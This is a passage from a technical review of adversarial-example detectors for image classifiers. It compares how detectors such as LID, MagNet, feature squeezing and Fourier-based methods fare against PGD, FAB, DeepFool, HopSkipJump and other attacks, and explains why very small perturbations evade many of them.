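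FAB's name may be part of the reason it is mistaken for a decision-based attack. Brendel and colleagues' decision-based attack is called the Boundary Attack, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) states that decision-based attacks "are also known as boundary attacks". A reader of that sentence could easily put a "Fast Adaptive Boundary" attack in the same group. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) avoids the confusion by grouping FAB with DeepFool, as attacks that push an image across the boundary, and treating label-only attacks separately.

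FAB's adversarial examples also resemble HopSkipJump's, in that both lie almost on the decision boundary. Croce and Hein chose not to run FAB directly on randomized classifiers because, this close to the boundary, a slight variation in the classifier would probably restore the correct label.

### Reading a detector's result on FAB

Moitra and colleagues' detector is a small three-layer network. Its detection score, which they call energy, is the average magnitude of the last layer's outputs. They trained it to give low energy to clean images and high energy to images altered by PGD, and set the cut-off so that about 5% of clean images exceed it. On CIFAR-100, they report an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 for FGSM and PGD but 0.5 for FAB, which is no better than guessing.

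Their explanation is that FAB's changes are too small to move the energy much, which is plausible. But they conclude that the detector fails on decision-based attacks, although none of the attacks they tested relied on labels alone. They listed only one other attack as decision-based, random Gaussian noise, which doesn't need the model at all. The detector scored 0.98 against it, one of its best results, while its worst was against FAB.

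Moitra and colleagues generated their attacks with Torchattacks. In the library's current version, FAB returns the original image unchanged if the classifier already misclassifies it, or if the attack finds no adversarial example within a limit on the perturbation's size. No detector can tell these images from clean ones. The classifier in this test was wrong on 41% of clean images, so a large part of the "adversarial" set may have been clean.

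Unchanged images can't account for the detector's failure on FAB, though. The classifier mislabeled 99 of every 100 FAB images when the attacker had full access to it. If 41 of those were mislabeled before the attack, FAB had altered the other 58. The detector stopped only 7 of the 99, and about 2 of those would be false alarms on unchanged images, so it would have caught only about 5 of the 58 altered ones.

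Against Carlini–Wagner, another minimum-norm attack, the detector flagged 61 of every 100 images. That is about the expected number if it flagged all 59 altered images and 5% of the 41 unchanged ones, assuming the library's Carlini–Wagner code also leaves misclassified images unchanged. If so, the reported AUC of 0.79 understates the detector's performance against this attack, and a minimum-norm objective was not enough to evade the detector. FAB and Carlini–Wagner may have produced perturbations of quite different sizes, so an evaluation should report perturbation sizes as well as attack names.

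A detector's failure on FAB is evidence that it is vulnerable to minimum-norm attacks, especially those that find very small changes, but not that it is vulnerable to attackers who see only labels. To test that, researchers have to run a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump and report how many queries it made, because its perturbations shrink as it makes more queries.

Calling FAB decision-based could also lead a defender to expect a stateful detector to flag FAB as it might flag HopSkipJump. However, FAB can run entirely on an attacker's private copy of the model.

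## Which attacks did eight detectors catch on the same test?

Comparing attacks fairly requires using the same classifiers and the same detectors for each. Aldahdooh and colleagues did this in a review first posted in 2021 and revised in 2022, which tested eight detectors against gradient-based, score-based and decision-based attacks. Few later comparisons cover all three types.

The test used four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes). One classifier was trained on each dataset, and accuracy on clean images was 98.7% for MNIST, 95.0% for SVHN, 89.1% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for Tiny-ImageNet. The attacks came from a public library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and were not designed to evade the detectors. Detection rates cover only images that fooled the classifier.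 FAB was not among the attacks, so the closest substitutes are DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0.

### How the detectors work

Four of the eight mainly measure displacement. KD+BU combines kernel density, which is higher when an image's activations lie close to those of training images in the predicted class, with Bayesian uncertainty, which is higher when the prediction varies more as the detector randomly switches off units of the network. LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances from an image's activations to their nearest neighbours to estimate how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. This number tends to grow faster around adversarial examples. For both KD+BU and LID, the defender trains a logistic regression, a simple two-class model, on clean images, attacked images and images with random noise, counting the noisy images as clean.

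NIC (neural-network invariant checking) learns which activations clean images produce in each layer and how those activations change from one layer to the next, then flags images that depart from these patterns. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce clean images, and flags an image if its reproduction differs too much from the original. The full MagNet defence also passes a cleaned-up copy to the classifier, but Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only the detector.

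Feature squeezing is a stability detector. It makes simplified copies of the image, one with fewer colour levels and two with different kinds of smoothing, and flags the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much on any of them.

DNR (deep neural rejection) and SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection) flag images that they classify with low confidence. In DNR, three extra classifiers take activations from different layers of the network, and a fourth combines their outputs. DNR flags an image when the fourth classifier has low confidence in every class. SFAD has a similar layout but processes the activations with noise and autoencoding. It also flags images when its prediction differs from the original classifier's.

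NSS, short for natural scene statistics, uses only the image, not the classifier. It summarises in 18 numbers how pixel values vary relative to their surroundings, and a model trained on PGD images uses those numbers to separate clean images from attacked ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that each detector flagged. KD+BU and LID had a different false positive rate for each attack, shown in brackets.

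| Detector | PGD, 8/255 | DeepFool | Square | HopSkipJump | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 92.3 (1.0) | 54.0 (1.4) | 0.0 (0.0) | 28.0 (7.2) | varies |
| LID | 94.4 (1.8) | 63.6 (6.1) | 85.8 (4.7) | 88.3 (11.2) | varies |
| NSS | 57.1 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 6.6 |
| Feature squeezing | 8.2 | 39.2 | 17.8 | 84.2 | 5.1 |
| MagNet | 0.6 | 57.3 | 94.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DNR | 11.3 | 30.2 | 52.9 | 38.8 | 10.0 |
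| SFAD | 29.5 | 89.6 | 93.9 | 95.6 | 10.9 |
| NIC | 100.0 | 84.9 | 61.9 | 67.5 | 10.1 |

PGD was the easiest of these attacks to detect for four detectors (KD+BU, LID, NSS and NIC) and the hardest for the other four, though for MagNet it was tied with HopSkipJump. KD+BU caught 92% of PGD images and 28% of HopSkipJump images, while feature squeezing caught 8% and 84%. MagNet caught 94% of Square images but under 1% of HopSkipJump images, even though neither attack uses gradients.

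Averaging results by the attacker's access to the model hides the differences between individual attacks. Feature squeezing caught 44% of images on average across 18 gradient-based settings and 48% across four black-box attacks, but its results for individual attacks ranged from 0.2% to 78% in the gradient-based group and from 18% to 84% in the black-box group.

Some of the low detection rates are no better than chance. MagNet flagged 0.6% of PGD images and 0.8% of clean ones, so it had no useful signal at this budget. NSS flagged Square Attack images less often than clean ones. Its designers based it on the traces that PGD leaves in pixel statistics, and Square Attack's stripes and blocks apparently leave different traces.

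### Changing the size without changing the attack

Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran PGD with several perturbation budgets, some in the L2 norm and others in the L-infinity norm. The attacker has the same access in every row below.

| PGD budget on CIFAR-10 | Largest possible L2 size | Feature squeezing | LID | KD+BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 0.25 | 73.6 | 30.5 (16.8) | 37.0 (6.8) |
| L2, 0.3125 | 0.31 | 67.1 | 51.8 (23.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |
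| L2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 45.4 | 78.0 (17.7) | 55.0 (9.3) |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8.2 | 94.4 (1.8) | 92.3 (1.0) |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.2 | 99.2 (0.3) | 99.9 (0.0) |

As the perturbation budget grows, LID's detection rate rises from 31% to 99% and feature squeezing's falls from 74% to almost zero. At 16/255, feature squeezing flagged far fewer attacked images than clean ones. The PGD images must have been so firmly in the wrong class that squeezing changed the model's predictions on them less than on clean images.

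The size of the changes also explains MagNet's success against Square Attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues gave Square a budget of 32/255 to 80/255, depending on the dataset, which is four to ten times PGD's 8/255. Even at 32/255, a perturbation that uses the whole budget on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 7. They also tested FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, at three budgets. MagNet caught 0.7% of FGSM images at 8/255, 3.1% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. MagNet can therefore catch a gradient-based attack at least as well as it catches Square when the changes are large enough, so its 94% detection rate on Square is weak evidence of how well it detects score-based attacks in general.

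HopSkipJump's perturbations were probably much smaller. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran it for 40 rounds with a limit of 100 evaluations. If that limit applied to the probes in each round, the attack made about 4,000 probes per image, plus the queries for its binary searches. In the earlier HopSkipJump table, 5,000 queries reduced the median L2 distance on CIFAR-10 to 0.21. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) write in *AdvCheck* that black-box perturbations are usually larger than white-box ones. In this test, that was true of Square because of its budget, but probably not of HopSkipJump.

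### Changing the access without changing the size

A further experiment with transfer attacks kept the budget fixed. The attacker's substitute model had nearly the same design as the target.

| PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Made on the target | Made on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 92.3 | 1.9 |
| LID | 94.4 | 2.8 |
| Feature squeezing | 8.2 | 46.4 |
| SFAD | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| NSS | 57.1 | 51.4 |
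| MagNet | 0.6 | 0.4 |

NSS and MagNet use only the image, and their results barely changed, as one would expect if the two sets of perturbations were similar in size and texture. KD+BU and LID use the target model's activations, and they went from catching nearly everything to almost nothing. Feature squeezing improved more than fivefold.

PGD had pushed these images deep into a wrong class of the substitute, but they probably ended up much closer to the target's decision boundary. That would make them easier for feature squeezing to catch and harder for a detector that looks for unusual activations. KD+BU and LID may also have dropped partly because the defender seems to have trained them on adversarial images made on the target, not the substitute. Feature squeezing wasn't trained on adversarial images, so that mismatch can't explain its improvement.

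This experiment shows that an attacker's access to the target can affect detection indirectly, because an attacker without the target's gradients has less control over where the image lands, even with the same budget.

### Why did feature squeezing miss most DeepFool images?

Feature squeezing caught 39% of DeepFool images and 84% of HopSkipJump images. If it only caught images near the decision boundary, the two rates should have been about the same.

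Many of these DeepFool images may not have been close to either the decision boundary or the original image. MagNet caught 57% of them but almost none of the PGD images at 8/255, so more than half of the DeepFool perturbations were probably larger or more visible than PGD's.

The classifier's softmax output may be responsible. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing a class's lead by how fast that lead shrinks. This works best with logits, but the classifier outputs probabilities. Suppose it has two classes and gives cat a probability of 99.99%. In logits, cat leads by 9.2. If that lead falls by m per unit of distance, the estimated distance is 9.2/m. In probabilities, cat leads by almost 1, but the lead falls by only about 0.0002m per unit because softmax is nearly flat at this level. The estimate is then about 5,000/m, more than 500 times too large. An attack that used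 these probabilities could land far past the boundary on its first step.

Large perturbations can't be the whole explanation, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, MagNet caught only 1.3% of DeepFool images, which suggests that the changes were small, yet feature squeezing caught only 37%. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 56% of images from the L-infinity version of Carlini–Wagner at κ = 0, which should also end near the boundary. Feature squeezing seems to catch images near the boundary more easily, but it still misses some. Detection also depends on whether blurring or reducing the colours undoes the particular perturbation.

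### Which patterns hold on other images?

On Tiny-ImageNet the results were as follows. Aldahdooh and colleagues left out DNR because it would have taken too long to train.

| Detector | PGD, 8/255 | DeepFool | Square | HopSkipJump | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 80.8 (4.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 33.1 (5.1) | 0.0 (0.0) | varies |
| LID | 91.5 (2.8) | 30.9 (17.7) | 89.3 (4.5) | 0.0 (0.0) | varies |
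| NSS | 58.2 | 27.2 | 95.0 | 60.2 | about 22 |
| Feature squeezing | 9.7 | 37.0 | 25.7 | 48.9 | 5.3 |
| MagNet | 0.6 | 1.3 | 81.7 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| SFAD | 7.6 | 72.3 | 75.7 | 69.2 | 16.4 |
| NIC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10.1 |

Feature squeezing again did much better against HopSkipJump than against PGD, although the gap shrank from 76 percentage points to 39. On SVHN it caught 94% of HopSkipJump images and 10% of PGD images. SFAD also did worst against PGD on all three colour datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it flagged PGD images half as often as clean ones, presumably because PGD had made the classifier unusually confident.

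Other patterns did not hold across datasets. LID caught 88% of HopSkipJump images on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny-ImageNet, while NSS went from catching 1.5% of Square images to catching 95%. KD+BU caught far more PGD images than HopSkipJump images on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it caught 61% of PGD images and 85% of HopSkipJump images. MagNet's higher detection rate for Square than for PGD also reversed on SVHN, where it caught 28% of Square images and 66% of PGD images.

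On MNIST, most of the differences disappeared. Feature squeezing caught at least 95% of PGD images at 32/255 and 64/255 and nearly all HopSkipJump images, while MagNet caught at least 98% of all these images. The digits are white strokes on a plain black background, so even a moderate change stands out. A detector tested only on MNIST could therefore look far more general than it is.

### What a detection rate of zero means

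In every test where KD+BU or LID had a detection rate of zero, its false positive rate was also zero, so it flagged no inputs, clean or adversarial.

The training method makes this outcome possible. Each attacked image is paired with a clean version and a noisy version, both labelled clean, so only about a third of the training images are attacked. If the logistic regression can't separate the groups well, it can still be right about two-thirds of the time by labelling everything clean. The noise is also matched to the size of the attack, so against Square on CIFAR-10, KD+BU had to tell attacked images from images with equally heavy random noise, which may also have looked unlike normal data.

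Small changes in the attack could switch a detector from flagging nothing to flagging many images. On Tiny-ImageNet, LID flagged no images when PGD had an L1 budget of 20. At a budget of 25, it flagged 55% of attacked images and 34% of clean ones. In the PGD table above, KD+BU's detection rate also changes sharply as the budget increases. It falls from 37% to 0.1% and then rises to 55%.

LID's fall from 88% to 0% on HopSkipJump doesn't show that its detection scores contained no information. A lower cut-off might have caught some of the images, but with more false alarms, and AUROC would have shown this. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that LID performs poorly because HopSkipJump leaves images at the boundary, where distances to neighbours are hard to interpret. But LID did well on CIFAR-10, where HopSkipJump also leaves images at the boundary.

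### How fair was the comparison?

Aldahdooh and colleagues trained KD+BU and LID separately for each attack, using 70% of the test images for training and 30% for testing. The two detectors' high rates were therefore measured as if the defender knew which attack was coming. The researchers trained NSS only on PGD images, at six budgets from about 8/255 to 128/255, and some of the PGD images in its test may also have been in its training set. They trained the other five detectors only on clean images.

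The detectors' cut-offs also differed. MagNet wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and SFAD 10.9%. Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for a 5% false positive rate with MagNet, but their cut-off was much stricter than that on the test images. With a looser cut-off, MagNet would have caught somewhat more attacks. SFAD's strong results against black-box attacks also deserve independent checking because Aldahdooh helped design it.

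NIC's result on Tiny-ImageNet needs the most caution. NIC caught 100% of images from every attack, including rotations and changes to a few pixels. Its average detection rate on gradient-based attacks rose from 79% on CIFAR-10 to 100% on Tiny-ImageNet, while the averages of the other six detectors all fell.

Overfitting could produce this result. NIC's models use up to 5,000 features per layer and a similarity measure that can fall off very quickly with distance, so they may treat any image they were not fitted to as abnormal. Aldahdooh and colleagues did not tune these settings because NIC takes so long to train. Its false positive rate of 10.1% is also close to the 10% of training images that its final stage is set to reject. If that rate was measured on images NIC had already seen, NIC might flag new clean images as often as it flags attacks. Running it on new clean photographs, some with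 harmless noise, would show whether it does.

### A second test with a decision-based attack

*Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (Uelwer, Michels and De Candido, 2021) compared two detectors that use only the classifier's outputs. One, proposed by Kwon and colleagues, applies a cut-off to the gap between the two highest class scores. The other is a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two groups, and uses all ten class scores. Half the test images were adversarial, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the table, BIM is the iterated sign-gradient attack that PGD builds on.

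| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Average L2 size | Accuracy using the top two scores | Accuracy using all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 0.08 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.06 | 93.5 | 93.6 |
| BIM | 0.23 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| FGSM | 2.72 | 70.4 | 72.6 |

The decision-based attack was the easiest to detect and FGSM was the hardest, even though FGSM's perturbations were by far the largest. This fits what the detectors measure, because the decision-based attack produces images near the classifier's decision boundary. Two classes have almost equal scores there, which is unusual for a clean image, so even a small perturbation can be detectable. FGSM's result looks worse than it should because the classifier still labelled 40% of its images correctly and the detectors had to flag those too.

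These detectors were also trained on the attack they were tested on. When Uelwer and colleagues mixed Boundary Attack and BIM images, the accuracy of the two-score method fell to 73%, while the support vector machine still reached 90%. A single cut-off can flag unusually small or unusually large gaps between the two scores, but not both, and BIM can produce large gaps because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

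### Do newer comparisons find the same pattern?

Recent detector studies usually leave out at least one kind of attacker access. Wan and Yang tested PGD, two self-tuning versions of it and AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box attacks into one result. *A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) covers four gradient-based attacks and Square. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) separates score-based from label-only attacks but includes no gradient-based ones. None of these studies can show whether the contrast between PGD and HopSkipJump holds for newer detectors.

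Two studies from 2026 allow a partial check. The first, *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues), gave PGD and the score-based Square attack the same budget of 8/255 on Tiny-ImageNet. Its simplest detector measures how close an image's CLIP embedding is to those of strongly attacked images. Square was almost as easy to detect as PGD, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.89. The detector did worse on Carlini–Wagner (0.66) and DeepFool (0.67), two gradient-based attacks that look for small changes.

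In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) retested feature squeezing and MagNet on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier. Feature squeezing classified images as clean or adversarial with 74% accuracy for PGD, 86% for Carlini–Wagner and 89% for Square. PGD was again the hardest of the three to detect, but not nearly as hard as in the older test. They group Square with "transfer/decision-based" attacks, although it needs class scores, and they tested no attack that uses only labels.

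MagNet showed the opposite pattern, with 81% accuracy for PGD and 44% for Square. Its results also depended on the classifier. MagNet's F1 score for PGD, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, fell from 0.78 to 0.01 when Kaul and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer. The finding that MagNet catches Square but misses PGD therefore applies to particular budgets and a particular implementation, not to MagNet or score-based attacks in general.

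## Why do the smallest perturbations escape many detectors?

Clean images differ from one another, so their detection scores are spread over a range. A displacement detector catches an attack only if the perturbation moves an image's score far enough to stand out from that range, and a very small perturbation may not move it that far.

### Comparing the shift with the spread

Let s(x) be the detection score of image x, and suppose the score never changes by more than L per unit of perturbation:

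|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L · ‖δ‖

If a detector's score has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size r shifts the score by at most Lr. A detector with cut-off τ can therefore flag the altered image only if the original already scored above τ − Lr. If the attacker starts from ordinary clean images, the detection rate at τ can't exceed the false positive rate at the lower cut-off τ − Lr. When Lr is small compared with the spread of clean scores, the two cut-offs flag nearly the same share of clean images, so no choice of τ separates attacked images from clean ones.

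If clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the limit has a simple form:

AUROC ≤ Φ(Lr / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Only the ratio of Lr to σ matters. Multiplying every detection score by ten would not help the defender, because L and σ would both grow tenfold.

### An example with 3,072 values

In a simple example, a linear classifier labels a photograph of 3,072 values as either cat or bird. Cat leads by 4 logits, and the absolute values of the weights that determine this lead add up to 1,000. An attacker who changes every value by t in the direction that most favors bird cuts the lead by 1,000t. The smallest L-infinity change that ties the two classes is therefore 4/1,000, or 0.004, about 1/255. With a fixed budget of 8/255, the attacker can continue until bird leads by about 27 logits.

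Suppose the detection score rises by exactly the L2 size of the perturbation (L = 1) and clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Change to each value | L2 size | Bird probability | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 11% |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 22% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.99999 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 54% |
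| 8/255 | 1.74 | Almost 1 | 3.48 | 0.99 | 97% |

The attacker has the same gradients in every row, and changing only where the attack stops takes the detector from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect.

An attacker who minimises the L2 size instead needs at most 0.22 here, and needs that much only when all the weights have the same magnitude. If the magnitudes vary, the attacker can concentrate on the values with the largest weights, and would need only about 0.18 if the weights followed a normal distribution.

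### When a small change has a large effect

The argument puts no limit on L, which can be very large for a score computed from a network's later layers. The example classifier is itself very sensitive, since its cat lead can fall by 1,000 per unit of L-infinity change. Every successful attack relies on this kind of sensitivity, because even a tiny change to the pixels has to change the final outputs enough to alter the label.

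If the detection score moved by 10 per unit of L2 change instead of 1, and clean scores kept the same spread, the smallest perturbation in the table would shift the score by 4.4 standard deviations, giving an AUROC of 0.999. But clean images may also be more spread out in the later layers, so a more sensitive score helps only if the spread of clean scores doesn't grow with the sensitivity.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with altered versions and measured how much the difference in activations grew from each layer to the next. For each layer, they set a limit on this growth based on harmless changes such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, about 88% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some layer, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, a single jump between layers made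 up 70% of the total growth in attacked images. However, a detector can't measure these jumps directly because it receives only the altered image, not the clean original.

Detection depends on a perturbation's pattern as well as its size. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) computes a detection score from differences between neighbouring pixels. On a test photograph of peppers, FGSM at 16/255 raised the score four- to fivefold and PGD roughly doubled it, while a smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%. Corbino illustrates the method only on this photograph and does not try a minimum-norm attack.

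A stability detector may even catch small perturbations more easily than large ones. The one in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2019) had an AUROC of 0.97 against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, but 0.84 and 0.68 against two settings of FGSM.

Tests that vary only the perturbation budget mostly fit the argument. In *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023), the AUROC of NSS, the detector based on pixel statistics, climbs steadily from 0.50 to 0.77 as PGD's L1 budget on CIFAR-10 rises from 5 to 30. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024), KD+BU, LID and the Mahalanobis detector all did very well against PGD at 8/255 and above. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's activations lie from the average for the nearest class, relative to their normal variation. At 1/255 the best detector was feature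 squeezing, which checks stability. It also did very well at 8/255 in this test, unlike in the eight-detector comparison, so it isn't always weak against PGD.

### Looking for attacks in the frequencies

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, tested a simple detector against both kinds of attack. It uses a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine pixel-by-pixel variation. For a colour channel X of N by N pixels, the strength of the pattern with l cycles in one direction and k in the other is

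|F(l, k)| = |Σₘ,ₙ X(m, n) · exp(−2πi(lm + kn)/N)|

Perturbations that look like random noise in the pixels can leave regular traces in these strengths. A CIFAR-10 image has three channels of 32 by 32 pixels, which give 3,072 strengths. A logistic regression or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns from them to separate clean images from attacked ones. A second version applies the same transform to the classifier's internal feature maps. Lorenz and colleagues call the first version black-box and the second white-box, but here the terms describe the detector's access to the classifier, not the attacker's.

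They trained and tested the detector separately for each attack. The table shows the random forest's results on CIFAR-10 input images. The last column is calculated from the F1 scores, because Lorenz and colleagues don't list false positive rates. If a test contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, then

false positive rate = 2 × detection rate / F1 − 1 − detection rate

| Attack | Attacked images missed | F1 | Clean images flagged |
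|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 0.98 | 5% |
| PGD | 0% | 0.95 | 10% |
| AutoAttack | 0% | 0.96 | 8% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 0.49 | 42% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 43% | 0.54 | 56% |

The miss rates for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner understate the failure, because the detector flagged clean images almost as often as adversarial ones and so was close to guessing. Even when trained on DeepFool, it flagged 47% of DeepFool images and 42% of clean ones. When trained on Carlini–Wagner, it flagged 57% of those images and 56% of clean ones. The version that uses feature maps did no better, flagging 53% of DeepFool images and about 50% of clean ones.

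Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because it changes images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. They compare attacks by multiplying each attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate, which gives 53% for DeepFool and zero for AutoAttack. This measure ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image would reduce it to zero for every attack.

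The version of the detector that uses only input images has no information about the classifier or its decision boundary, so it can respond to the size and pattern of a perturbation but not to how close the image lies to the boundary.

An earlier test supports perturbation size as the main explanation. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) describes running AutoAttack with smaller and smaller budgets against the random forest. The rates for clean images can again be calculated from the F1 scores.

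| AutoAttack budget | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: attacked / clean images flagged | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: attacked / clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% / 4% | 100% | 99% / 29% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% / 13% | 100% | 91% / 45% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 95% / 28% | 100% | 72% / 67% |
| 1/255 | 50% | 77% / 41% | 99.9% | 56% / 55% |

On ImageNet, AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 fooled the classifier almost every time, and the detector did no better than chance. AutoAttack is mainly a fixed-budget attack, so an attacker can escape this detector by setting a small enough budget, without using a minimum-norm method. On CIFAR-10, the smaller budget makes the attack less effective, and at 1/255 it works on only half the images.

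The 2021 paper reports that the detector caught 99.3% of attacked ImageNet images at 8/255. Judging by the table, the same detector also seems to have flagged about 29% of clean images.

### Does a higher resolution help?

In the 2022 study, Lorenz and colleagues also shrank ImageNet images to widths of 32, 64 and 128 pixels and trained a classifier at each size. The table shows the share of attacked images that the random forest missed when it used only the input images.

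| Attack | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| AutoAttack | 11% | 4% | 0.7% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 48% | 52% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The detector caught PGD images more easily as image size increased, and the implied false positive rate in the PGD test fell from 36% to 17%. It still could not tell DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner images from clean ones. At 128 pixels, it flagged 48% of both adversarial and clean images in the DeepFool test, and 59% of both in the Carlini–Wagner test.

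The perturbation's L2 norm probably explains much of this. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so a larger image allows a larger total change. At 8/255, the maximum L2 norm is 1.74 for 32×32 images, 3.48 for 64×64 and 6.96 for 128×128. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its perturbation need not grow with the image. A detector that seems to improve with resolution may therefore be improving only against attacks that use their whole budget.

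### What is known about FAB alone?

Very few studies report a detection rate for FAB alone. Many include it through AutoAttack, but in its standard mode AutoAttack runs FAB only on the images where its earlier attacks failed, so the combined result gives almost no information about FAB. Moitra and colleagues do report a separate result for FAB, an AUC of 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

Another comes from a 2021 study by Lorenz and colleagues, who ran each part of AutoAttack on all the test images. They used the targeted version of FAB in the L-infinity norm, with a limit of 8/255. The classifiers were undefended WideResNets, and each detector used logistic regression on 1,000 samples per dataset. The table shows F1 scores as percentages. APGD is the self-tuning version of PGD with the usual loss.

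| Dataset | Detector | APGD | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fourier, input images | 94 | 60 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fourier, feature maps | 96 | 55 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 53 | 49 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 49 | 46 | 48 |
| ImageNet | Fourier, input images | 82 | 60 | 78 |
| ImageNet | Fourier, feature maps | 97 | 52 | 92 |
| ImageNet | LID | 61 | 45 | 59 |
| ImageNet | Mahalanobis | 60 | 66 | 57 |

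With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, flagging a random half gives an F1 of about 50, and flagging every image gives 67. No detector scored above 67 on FAB. The Fourier detectors scored clearly higher on APGD, but LID and Mahalanobis did poorly against every attack in this test, so their low scores on FAB are weak evidence about FAB in particular. Lorenz and colleagues also tried 13 layers of the CIFAR-10 classifier one at a time, and the best F1 for FAB was 58. Small perturbations have a larger effect in later layers, but that did not help this detector.

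Perturbation size alone doesn't explain Square's result on CIFAR-10. Its perturbations are about as large as APGD's, yet the F1 on input images was only 64. Their different texture may be the reason, as it seemed to be for NSS.

The ImageNet figures need the same caution as Moitra and colleagues' result, because the classifier misclassified about 22% of clean images and the attack code may have left those images unchanged. On CIFAR-10 this could affect only about 6% of images, too few to explain the low scores.

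### How good a substitute is DeepFool?

DeepFool is the nearest substitute for FAB that researchers test regularly. Like FAB, it is designed to stop just past the decision boundary, but FAB usually finds a smaller change. A displacement detector will therefore probably do somewhat better on DeepFool than it would on FAB.

*New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* compares seven detectors, with DeepFool among the attacks. The table shows AUROC for three of the detectors on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 classifier.

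| Detector | FGSM, budget 0.1 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.999 | 0.61 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.998 | 0.66 |
| The paper's own detector | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The paper's own detector is a small neural network, trained on attacked images, that processes feature maps from five parts of the classifier as a sequence. Its result shows that DeepFool's perturbations leave usable traces in the features, although LID and Mahalanobis mostly miss them. The limit on detection therefore depends on the score a detector computes, and a different score from the same classifier can do much better.

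On CIFAR-10, LID's AUROC was 0.96 against DeepFool and 0.73 against PGD at a budget of 0.02. This contradicts the expected order, but DeepFool may not have stopped near the boundary. The paper describes an attack that works with softmax outputs, which can make it overshoot, as in the eight-detector comparison. In the paper's one example of a DeepFool image, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 91%. A DeepFool result is a good guide to FAB only if the perturbations are small and the images end close to the boundary, so studies should report both perturbation size and distance from the boundary.

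The low-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack is another possible substitute. Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The Mahalanobis detector was 91% accurate on PGD and 74% accurate on Carlini–Wagner, while MagNet's accuracy fell from 81% to 57%. Kaul and colleagues' own method scored 98% and 97%, so a detector can stay accurate on this attack.

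### Newer detectors that look inside the network

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 use internal features, where a small change to the pixels can have a large effect. Their published tests give little evidence about minimum-norm attacks.

Yun and colleagues combine two detection scores, recovery testing and logit-layer testing. Recovery testing uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. An attack that disturbs a few layers should produce unusually large reconstruction errors. Logit-layer testing is a stability check that slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its features. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

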